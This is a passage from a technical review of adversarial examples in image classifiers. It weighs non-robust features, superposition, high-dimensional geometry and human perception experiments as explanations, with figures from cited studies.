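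Li and colleagues divided each method's accuracy by the accuracy it reached with the original images, then took the lowest of the four ratios. This was 0.791 for the robust images and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. The non-robust images worked well for supervised learning but much worse for the other three methods, so Li and colleagues describe the faint patterns as shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

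This changes the meaning of "useful" more than it contradicts the earlier experiment. The patterns do predict labels on clean images, as Ilyas and colleagues claimed, and training without labels does less to favor learning them. The transfer results are a bigger problem for the earlier account. Perturbations transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when both were ResNet-50s. If any good learner would find these patterns in the data, the perturbations should have transferred between those networks too. In these tests, training method affected transfer much more than architecture did.

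Li and colleagues also retested the robust images with AutoAttack. In supervised learning, robust accuracy at the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 was 18.9%, not far below the 21.9% in the original paper. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 4 brightness levels, it ranged from near zero to about 12% across the four ways of learning. They conclude that the data cannot be the only source of the vulnerability. That seems right, but the data still plays some part, since robust accuracy was 18.9% with the robust images and zero with ordinary training.

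*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random relabelling with five collections of small medical scans and slides. Networks trained on the relabelled images scored 59.2% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. Because the new labels were random, Goh's leakage may account for part of these scores.

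Mouton and colleagues also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, both on clean images and on images damaged by noise, blur, compression and other faults:

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, clean | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue slides, damaged | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, clean | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans, damaged | 27.7% | 60.9% |

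The faint patterns help on images like those in the training set but are unreliable when conditions change. Adversarial training did better on damaged images in every collection except the chest X-rays. The networks were all convolutional, the images were all 32 by 32 pixels, and the damage was artificial, so the figures may not apply to scans from another hospital.

### Superposition

A different explanation starts from how a network stores what it has learned. Here a feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, the numbers that the layer outputs. If a network represents a concept such as "wheel" by the direction vᵢ, and the concept is present with strength aᵢ, the layer's output is roughly

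h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_Mv_M.

A layer with d outputs has room for only d perpendicular directions, but a network may need many more features than that. A ResNet-18 for ImageNet, for instance, has to distinguish 1,000 classes using 512 numbers. Superposition is the network's solution: it stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. To read feature j, a later layer projects h onto vⱼ. If each direction has length 1, the result is

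vⱼᵀh = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼᵀvᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j.

The first term is the feature's own activation, and the sum is interference from the others. On ordinary images most features are absent, so the interference stays small. Suppose feature j overlaps with 100 others by 0.1 each. If three of those are present at a strength of 0.5, they shift the reading of j by at most 0.15. An attacker who changes all 100 by 0.05, each in the harmful direction, shifts it by 0.5. As with the linear score, many small changes add up, but here the changes are to features instead of pixels. Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that this interference might explain adversarial examples.

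### Attacks that exploit the overlaps

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) first tested the idea in a network small enough to analyse completely. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The network compresses the input x to a few numbers, h = Wₑx, then computes a score for each class c as w_cᵀh. Because h has fewer numbers than there are classes, the class directions w_c have to overlap.

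To move the answer from class j to class k, an attacker has to increase the difference between their scores. A perturbation δ changes that difference by (w_k − w_j)ᵀWₑδ, and for a given Euclidean length the change is largest when

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j).

In these networks, the directions that Wₑ assigns to the evidence for a class closely match the directions used to read it out. To switch the network's answer from class j to class k, the attacker's best change to the evidence for any third class i is therefore proportional to wᵢᵀ(w_k − w_j). If all the directions were perpendicular, this would be zero, and the attacker could only add real evidence for class k or remove it for class j. When the directions overlap, changing the evidence for unrelated classes also helps, so the attacker can change the network's answer without changing the correct one.

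PGD found almost exactly the perturbations the formula predicts. The cosine similarity between the two (1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30. For random directions, it was about 0. This agreement is unsurprising and would hold even without superposition, because PGD follows the gradient, and in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference in scores.

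The control experiments are better evidence. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, the class directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With the number of dimensions fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily as they added classes. When they forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

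They then measured how often attacks transferred between networks trained from different random starting points. A network tends to arrange its features so that those that often occur together interfere less, so strong correlations in the data leave little room for the arrangement to vary. With uncorrelated inputs, the arrangements differed and 5% of attacks transferred. The figure rose to 33% when features occurred in pairs and to 98% when correlations linked all the classes in a ring. Rotating a whole arrangement does not change the best attack, because the overlaps between features stay the same.

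An independent replication in 2026 reproduced all three toy results, with some differences in size. With five dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 97.3% for five classes to 30.1% for twenty. Without superposition, attacks still matched the formula but failed to change the answer. When dimensions were scarce, features that occurred together often merged into a shared direction instead of staying separate, which complicates the account of how features are arranged.

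For a more realistic test, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on four image collections, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They measured how much each successful perturbation raised or lowered every class score, and compared these changes with the overlaps between the class directions. They excluded the original and new classes because including them would have inflated the correlation. In one example, a perturbation that changed the classification from truck to car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, the average correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100.

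Some of this match is built in, since the network computes all the class scores from the same few numbers. The correlation also describes the form of an attack but is little guide to how easily the attack succeeds. With one dimension per class, as on CIFAR-10 at 10 dimensions, the overlaps explain little, yet ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with more than enough dimensions in their last layer are still very easy to fool. Interference in earlier layers might be responsible, but the features there are unknown and much harder to study. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

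### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

If crowded features make a network vulnerable, training it to resist attacks should make it crowd them less. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this with networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. When every feature is present in every input, superposition helps little. When features are rare, a network can represent more of them, because fewer interfere at a time. They trained 30 networks on data in which features were rare to different degrees, and attacked each with a perturbation 10% as long as an average input.

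The more features a network packed into each dimension, the more the attacks increased its reconstruction error, except that vulnerability dipped when features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the packing, and in the examples Gorton and Lewis examined, average interference was about twice as high in ordinary networks as in adversarially trained ones. Some adversarially trained networks were more robust than their packing would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

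For real networks the evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the true list of features. Gorton and Lewis applied sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions in a long list, to ResNet18s that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against attacks of various strengths. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They say they can think of no other explanation.

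The account of Ilyas and colleagues suggests that reduced superposition could be a side effect of robustness rather than its cause. If adversarial training makes a network discard faint features, the network has fewer features to store and so less superposition. Testing which explanation is right would require changing superposition in a real network and seeing whether robustness changes too, and Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they have no way to do that.

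They also found that attacked images activate more of the autoencoder's directions than clean images. In the last stage of the ResNet18, PGD raised the average number of active directions from 126 to 351. We would expect this increase if attacks work by slightly changing many features at once, but an autoencoder may also need more directions to describe any unfamiliar activation.

Measurements of a network's internal activity can be a poor guide to its robustness. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained 45 small networks on adversarially perturbed images of handwritten digits. The group that lost the least accuracy under the type of attack it had trained on also had the internal representations that moved furthest. However, that attack was weak and barely affected even undefended networks.

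### How far the two accounts agree

Both accounts explain why perturbations look like noise, why they transfer and why robustness is costly, but they explain them differently:

| | Non-robust features | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-like appearance | The patterns predict the label, but people don't use them | The perturbation nudges many unrelated features at once |
| Transfer | Networks learn the same faint patterns from similar data | Correlations in the data lead networks to arrange their features alike |
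| Cost of robustness | The network gives up useful information | The network gives up room for features |

The findings on transfer fit superposition a little better. Networks trained with and without labels need different features and might well arrange them differently, which would explain why Li and colleagues saw so little transfer between them. But none of these studies measured whether the arrangements differ.

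The accounts differ on whether a larger network can become robust without losing accuracy on unperturbed images. If robustness requires a network to give up information, that accuracy should fall however large the network is. If robustness mainly requires more capacity to keep features separate, a wider network should be able to recover the lost accuracy. Mądry and colleagues found that robust networks need more capacity, which fits the second prediction. This doesn't rule out the first, because a network may need extra capacity just to fit a more complicated decision boundary.

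For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature's fragility depends on the pattern in the images and on how much the attacker can change them. Stevinson and colleagues disagree, arguing that the same feature could be robust in a network that keeps it perpendicular to the directions that decide the answer, and fragile in one that does not. This cannot be true of every feature, because an attacker can erase a checkerboard of strength 0.01 from an image no matter how the network stores it.

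Both accounts can still be right about different perturbations, or different parts of one perturbation. Superposition fits Nakkiran's attacks well, since they could exploit overlaps peculiar to one network, like the toy attacks that transferred only 5% of the time. It explains the relabelling experiment less easily, because there a new network learned from perturbations to classify clean images. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain mixtures of features that are useful in themselves, but they did not test this. The simpler explanation is that some of the faint patterns predict the label.

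Superposition suggests that designers could try giving features more dimensions. But widening a layer may not be enough, because training can leave most of its dimensions unused. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with 384 dimensions and no narrow layer, while increasing weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. As the penalty grew, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the attacks and the overlaps rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

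## Does high-dimensional geometry make the vulnerability unavoidable?

If the vulnerability comes from the features a network learns or from the way it stores them, a network that learned differently could avoid it. Some theorists argue that no classifier can avoid it, because of how distances behave in spaces with thousands of dimensions. Their theorems cover every architecture and training method, but each relies on an assumption about how images are distributed in the space, and photographs may not meet that assumption.

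### Concentration of measure

On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate of a random point has a size of about 1/√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, that is about 0.018. If a flat cut through the centre divides the sphere in half, a point's distance from the cut is the size of its coordinate perpendicular to the cut. Nearly every point therefore lies very close to the cut, even though two random points are typically 1.41 apart.

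Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use a known bound on this effect. The points that belong to one half, or lie within a distance ε of it along the surface, make up at least

1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

of the whole sphere. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, a distance of 0.1 takes in 55% of the surface. In 3,072 dimensions, it takes in all but about one point in seven million.

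The same holds for sets of any shape. By an isoperimetric inequality, of all sets that cover half the sphere, a half-sphere grows the least when every point within ε of the set is added to it. So if a classifier gives a label to at most half the sphere, almost every point with that label is close to a point with a different label. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

### Two concentric spheres

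Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a problem to which the theory applies exactly. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which sphere it is on. After training on 50 million points, a ReLU network with two hidden layers made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Yet a version of PGD that moves only along the sphere, so that the correct answer never changes, found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

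Their theorem links this distance to the error rate. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million gives 0.21. Making ten thousand times fewer errors only doubles the distance. Gilmer and colleagues trained three different designs, including an eight-layer ReLU network with 29 million parameters, and all of them came close to this limit. On this problem, architecture mattered only through the error rate.

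The theorem assumes that the data cover the sphere evenly and that the model makes some errors. Handwritten digits behave differently. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that contains 1% of the MNIST digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at a distance of only 1.3. The geometry of the digits would let a classifier keep its errors about five times further away.

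High dimension also explains why random testing misses such errors. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found adversarial perturbations for 94.2% of the ImageNet photographs they tested on a ResNet-50. They then applied 2,000 random perturbations to each of those photographs, up to ten times as large as the successful attack. For 97.5% of the photographs, none of the 2,000 changed the network's answer. They also prove that the chance of a random perturbation moving a point across a flat boundary a fixed distance away shrinks exponentially with the dimension.

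### Theorems for any classifier

Photographs do not lie on a sphere, so Shafahi and colleagues also proved a theorem for the cube of all images with values between 0 and 1. Suppose that images of a class are nowhere more than U times as dense as they would be if they filled the cube evenly, and that the classifier gives the class no more than half the cube. Then a random image from the class is either misclassified or within a Euclidean distance ε of an image with another label, with probability at least

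1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

(The published theorem has a misprint in the exponent, which *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* corrects.)

Image size does not appear in this bound. If the class fills the cube evenly, U is 1, and more than 99% of its images are within distance 1 of an error. A change of length 1 spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels alters each value by less than one brightness level. But once U exceeds about 145, the bound at this distance drops below zero. Confining eight of an image's values to half their range already makes U at least 256. Since neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, the true U must be far larger.

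The theorem is also weak for ℓ∞ budgets, which most tests use. If a classifier checks only whether one pixel value is lighter than mid-grey, an attacker who can change each value by up to 0.031 can flip its answer on only about 6% of uniformly distributed images. Shafahi and colleagues show that examples like this nearly match their bound, so a better proof would not strengthen it much.

Shafahi and colleagues also asked whether larger images are harder to defend, by replacing each MNIST pixel with a block of b × b copies. They prove that the perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier then becomes exactly b times as long, just as the image itself does. Higher resolution alone therefore does not lower the limit on robustness, which fits Tanay and Griffin's result for stretched digits. Image content seems to matter more. Digits enlarged to 56 pixels a side have about as many dimensions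 as CIFAR-10 images, yet networks trained on CIFAR-10 were much easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of the photographs. They call the question of whether the vulnerability is inevitable "ill-posed", because the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures a perturbation.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, instead assume that a smooth generative model produces the images. The model is a function g that turns a random vector z into a picture, and the entries of z follow a standard normal distribution. Among sets of equal probability under this distribution, half-spaces (the regions on one side of a flat boundary) grow least when extended by a fixed distance, as *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019)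 explains. It follows that if a classifier gives two labels equally often, at least 95% of the vectors z lie within a distance of 2 from a vector with the other label, however many entries z has. With 1,000 entries, z has a typical length of about 32. If the picture changes by at most L for each unit of change in z, then for those vectors a change of length 2L in the picture is enough to alter the label. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that, under their assumption, some perturbations transfer between any classifiers with low error.

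These bounds apply to people as well as networks. If people withstand changes too small to see, the bounds can guarantee errors in photographs only for larger changes, and so would not explain why networks fail under tiny ones. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 theoretical text on deep learning, similarly concludes that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

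The same mathematics can apply to the network's weights instead of the images. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that random convolutional ReLU networks of any fixed depth have adversarial examples, whatever their width. The proof does not assume that images are spread out, but it covers only untrained networks.

### Are photographs spread out enough?

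Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might Be Avoidable*, worked out when a robust classifier can exist. They call a class localised if nearly all its images fall within a set of volume at most

C · exp(−an),

where n is the number of dimensions and the rate a depends on the perturbation budget. A robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised in this way. That is not sufficient, because two tiny sets can still lie side by side. If the classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist.

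*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* measures localisation in photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures. For each class, the researchers found the volume of the smallest box that held all the images, with its sides along the directions in which the images varied most. The volume shrank exponentially with dimension, at a rate that increased with resolution. For the seeds, the rate averaged 0.80 at 32 pixels a side and 2.91 at 96. The cube theorem guarantees adversarial examples only if the mean squared change per value, multiplied by π, exceeds this rate. Typical successful attacks had a mean squared change of 0.0001 or less, which is thousands of times too small. The estimates are rough, because the researchers had to generate most of the images by flipping, cropping and otherwise altering a few hundred originals per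 class. But the gap is so wide that the cube theorem is very unlikely to explain these attacks.

The networks nonetheless became easier to attack at higher resolution. The researchers made versions of large pictures at sizes from 64 to 400 pixels a side and trained 192 networks, covering four architectures with and without defences. They took the most robust network at each size and measured the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. From the smallest size to the largest, the required change fell about 6-fold for food and more than 20-fold for AI-generated pictures, which the networks had to sort by the program that made them. It increased relatively little when the attacker chose the wrong answer in advance. For the seeds, the squared change had to be 3.8 times as large at 64 pixels and 2.3 times as large at 400.

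These drops fall between two simple predictions. If larger pictures behaved like digits with copied pixels, the required mean squared change would stay the same for the best possible classifier. If a perturbation of fixed Euclidean length were enough at every size, the required mean squared change would fall 39-fold, in line with the number of pixels. Real pictures gain detail with resolution, and the drops may occur because networks come to depend on that detail. Gradients that grow with the number of inputs during ordinary training could have the same effect, and the experiments do not separate these two explanations.

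### When training misses a robust solution

A robust classifier may exist without training ever finding it. For the two spheres, a perfect classifier only has to measure the length of the input. One of the designs that Gilmer and colleagues tested can represent this exactly, because its hidden units square their inputs. After a suitable rotation of the input, its boundary is

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

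and it makes no errors if every α lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. With 50 million training points, all 500 values ended up in this range. With one million, the network still made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but more than half of its values were wrong. On a typical input, values that are too high and too low offset one another. An attacker can move the input towards directions where they don't.

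Gilmer and colleagues also started the network at a perfect solution and kept training it. After 1,000 steps, they could find adversarial examples again. The average loss had improved while the worst-case loss had become much worse. The architecture could represent a perfect solution, but optimizing the training objective moved the weights away from it.

*Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence* (Bortolussi and Sanguinetti, 2018) gives an informal reason to expect this in images. If the data vary in only a few directions, training determines the decision boundary in those directions and leaves it close to random in all the others. Among thousands of random angles, some will bring the boundary very near the data. The low dimensionality that helps a network learn from few examples can therefore also make it fragile, much as in boundary tilting.

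In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023), Frei, Vardi and colleagues prove a stronger result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They assume the data form clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular. Many networks fit such data, and gradient-based training tends towards a particular kind, a preference researchers call implicit bias. These networks classify new points well but fail under small perturbations, even though robust networks that fit the same data exist.

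A linear score shows how this can happen. Suppose there are k clusters with perpendicular centres μ₁ to μₖ, all at a distance R from the origin, and labels yⱼ of +1 or −1. The score

s(x) = (y₁μ₁ᵀx + … + yₖμₖᵀx) / R²

gives the right answer at every centre, but it combines all the centres, so an attacker can move a little against each of them at once. The boundary is only R/√k away. A classifier that looks for the nearest centre can withstand a change of about 0.71R. With 100 clusters, this makes it seven times as robust. Frei and colleagues' theorem concerns simplified data and shallow networks, but it clearly separates what a network can represent from what training chooses.

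Network size may also stop training from finding a robust solution. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a network with p parameters that fits n training points in d dimensions more closely than the noise in their labels should allow. They measure its smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. For inputs of length about 1, this constant must be at least about

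√(nd/p).

A smooth fit therefore needs about nd parameters, whereas about n are enough if the fit doesn't have to be smooth. The proof uses concentration of measure. When the dimension d is large, a smooth function takes nearly the same value at almost every point, so the chance that it matches n noisy labels is roughly exp(−nd/L²), where L is its Lipschitz constant. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a family with p parameters contains about eᵖ distinct functions, so p has to be at least about nd/L² for one of them to be likely to match the labels.

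CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions, so nd ≈ 154 million. For ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images at the usual size, nd is roughly 190 billion. Photographs vary in far fewer directions than they have pixel values, so the effective d, and with it the required number of parameters, may be much smaller. The law is consistent with Mądry and colleagues' finding that robust networks need extra capacity. But it gives only a necessary condition, so a network with nd parameters can still be fragile. The law is a reason to use larger networks rather than a new kind of computation.

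### Perceptual manifolds

A recent geometric explanation concerns the network's own categories. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define the perceptual manifold of a class c as the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to it:

{ x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 },

where D is the number of values in an image. To sample this set, they start from an image of uniform random noise, repeatedly change it in the direction that most increases the probability of class c, clip any value outside the valid range, and stop when the probability passes 0.9.

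They measure the spread of the samples by the participation ratio. If λ₁ to λ_D are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, the ratio is

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

It equals D when all the variances are equal and is close to 1 when one direction dominates. As a check, they estimate dimension from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours. The number of samples this method needs grows exponentially with the dimension, so for networks it gives only lower bounds.

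| Network or images | Values per image | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class | 3,072 | about 10 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 |
| Natural images of one kind of scene | 150,528 | about 20 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 |

For CLIP, the set consists of images whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 to the vector of a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom". Natural images usually have a similarity of about 0.3 to a vague caption. Using a string of random letters as the caption gave sets as high-dimensional as those for real captions.

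Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between people and networks exponential misalignment. They explain adversarial examples by arguing that an ordinary network's "cat" set fills so much of image space that every picture lies close to it. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios (a measure of the sets' dimension), and random noise images were further from the sets with lower ratios. Samples from most networks look like noise, but some from the most robust networks, in classes with ratios of about 80 to 140, are recognisable as horses, dogs and deer.

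They support the argument with a toy model in which the perceptual manifold is an ellipsoid with d dimensions and a random centre. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Each missing dimension adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. In their simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

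### What the participation ratio measures

The network's set has all 3,072 dimensions, not 3,060 or 250, whether the network is robust or fragile. A network's probabilities change continuously with the input, so if it is more than 90% confident in an image, it is also more than 90% confident in every image close enough to it, in any direction. The participation ratio describes only how evenly the samples spread. If the ellipsoid model used the true dimension, d would equal D for every network and the first term would vanish. The model can still be a useful guide if d counts only the wide directions, but the simulation's full-dimensional case is not very close to the scale of real attacks. A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, whereas an ℓ∞ budget of 8 brightness levels allows at most 1.74.

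The starting point also affects the measured participation ratio. Uniform noise varies equally in all directions, so its ratio is 3,072. If a network is fragile, a small change takes a noise image past the threshold, and the finished sample is still nearly the original noise. The ratio of 3,060 then mostly reflects where the search began. Samples that started from photographs and moved only slightly would have a ratio close to that of photographs, although they would belong to the same set. Salvatore and colleagues did start some searches from natural images, and found distances slightly shorter than those from noise. This supports their claim that the set is close to every picture, but not that high dimension is the reason. Starting from noise also creates part of the link between dimension and distance, because samples that move less keep more of the noise's spread.

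The 90% confidence threshold makes the comparison between networks less fair. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident in ordinary test images, while robust ones are usually 60–70% confident in those they classify correctly. Reaching 90% takes a robust network well above its normal confidence, which probably lengthens the search and changes the samples more.

The measurement for people covers only the spread of natural images in each class. It leaves out sketches, strange colours and visible static, in which people also recognise cats. If faint perturbations cannot fool a person, that person must still see a cat after a small change to the picture in any direction, so the set of images people recognise as cats is full-dimensional too. Even so, an ordinary network confidently labels images as cats that people would see as pure noise, and that difference does not depend on how one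 counts dimensions.

The correlation across the 18 networks does not establish the cause either. Adversarial training pushes the regions of other classes away from the training images. If it also pushed them away from noise, the search would have to go further and the participation ratio would fall. Adversarial training would then cause both the robustness and the lower ratio, without the lower ratio making the network robust. Salvatore and colleagues point out that nobody had trained these networks to reduce the dimension of their perceptual manifolds. This makes the correlation more striking, but it also means the idea has not been tested directly.

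## Are people fooled by the same perturbations?

The geometric theorems apply to people too, and Borji's case against present architectures depends on human vision being far more robust. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, argue that conclusive evidence of such robustness would show that a similar mechanism is possible in machines. They add that if such perturbations also fool the brain, engineers may do better to build systems that stay safe when their vision component fails.

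People differ from networks in how they process images as well as in how they learn. The visual cortex has many more feedback connections than feedforward ones, whereas the networks in these experiments mostly pass information in one direction. The eye sees sharply only near the centre of gaze and moves around a scene.

### A brief glimpse

Elsayed and colleagues optimised each perturbation against ten convolutional networks at once, relying on it to transfer to people. In front of each network, they added a layer that imitates the eye's blur away from the centre of gaze. The perturbation could change pixel values by up to 32 brightness levels out of 255, which is visible on a screen. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a fifth of a second of high-contrast random patterns. The short exposure leaves the brain little time to use feedback. Thirty-eight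 people had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog or spider and snake.

As a control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps the amount and texture of the change but breaks its alignment with the picture. The upright perturbations fooled two networks outside the original ten 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of their answers. People also made more mistakes with the upright version. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, describe an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, and report that the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points.

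The perturbation may have caused those extra errors just by hiding an important part of the animal. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also showed pictures that belonged to neither class, with a perturbation budget of 40 levels. In a cat-or-dog session, for example, a picture of an aeroplane might be perturbed towards "dog". People chose the target class more often than chance for all three pairs of classes, so the perturbations carried some information about the target class that people could use.

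With unlimited time, people generally recognised the original object. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback and sideways connections in the brain may correct the first impression. But they point out that people may be just as vulnerable to other perturbations, which an attacker couldn't find using networks that lack those connections. A longer look also gives the eye more information, so comparing short and unlimited viewing doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog test without a time limit, the error rate was still 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones. They accept that some of the original effect may come from hidden detail.

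### Subtle perturbations without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then reduced the budget to between 2 and 16 brightness levels and let people look for as long as they liked at two altered versions of the same photograph, shown side by side. In one experiment, 389 participants saw pairs such as two pictures of an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They had to say which looked more like a cat or, in other blocks of trials, more like a truck. Both pictures plainly showed an omelette, so participants could not use its presence to choose between them.

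Even at a budget of 2 levels, people chose the version that the networks favoured 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A network that was not used to make the perturbations chose that version 85.3% of the time. The human preference grew with the budget. Averaged over all four budgets, it was about 3 to 7 percentage points above chance in each of three such experiments.

These perturbations affect people far less than they affect an undefended network. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people what a picture showed, participants made relatively few errors even at 16 levels. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Ilyas and colleagues attacked got every answer wrong after much smaller changes. A forced choice between two nearly identical pictures can detect a very weak influence, but it doesn't show that the influence would change what anyone says they see.

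A forced choice can also measure guesswork. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people can often predict which label a machine will give to an adversarial image, even one that looks like television static, but this does not show that they would make the same mistake themselves. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, and found that agreement dropped to near chance once the experimenters controlled the choice of images and answers. The omelette experiment is less open to this objection, because people chose differently between the same two pictures when the question changed.

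The attacked network's architecture made little difference to whether people were influenced. Perturbations from a convolutional network and from a self-attention network, trained on the same data to about the same accuracy, both biased people's choices. When the two kinds appeared side by side, people more often picked the image perturbed using the self-attention network as the better example of the target class, perhaps because its perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely. Self-attention is less like the visual cortex than convolution, so Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that the shared sensitivity comes mainly from statistical patterns in natural images. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' account that perturbations carry real information about labels, and suggests that people can use a little of that information.

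Veerabadran and colleagues offer four reasons why people respond much less than networks to these perturbations. Networks train on less varied data, learn only to classify, represent objects and depth implicitly if at all, and usually lack feedback connections. The first two reasons concern training rather than architecture.

### Perturbations from robust networks

Those experiments mostly used ordinary networks to design the perturbations. Perturbations designed with adversarially trained networks affect people far more. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people a picture for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose one of nine animal categories. They designed the perturbations with four versions of a ResNet-50, one trained ordinarily and three trained against attacks of different strengths.

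At an ℓ2 budget of 30, perturbations from the robust network trained at a budget of 3 changed about 90% of people's answers. When the researchers designed perturbations to suggest a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network had almost no effect. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted a second robust network. A perturbation that fools a robust network has to alter patterns that survive small changes, and people seem to rely on many of the same patterns.

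The results hardly changed as viewing time increased from 100 to 800 milliseconds. If feedback corrected these errors, longer viewing should have reduced them.

It is less clear that the people were wrong, because if the altered picture now contains a dog's face, "dog" may be a reasonable answer. An ℓ2 length of 30 is enough to change every value in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph by about 20 brightness levels, or to repaint a square about 35 pixels wide with a typical change of half the brightness range. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that a budget above 20 is enough to change a person's answer by pasting in another object. In the 2023 experiment, however, blending in a photograph of the target category at the same budget had no effect, so the network had found a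 much more efficient change.

### Sensitive neurons and stable behaviour

Guo and colleagues looked for much smaller perturbations that would affect the brain directly. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that supports object recognition. For each site they measured

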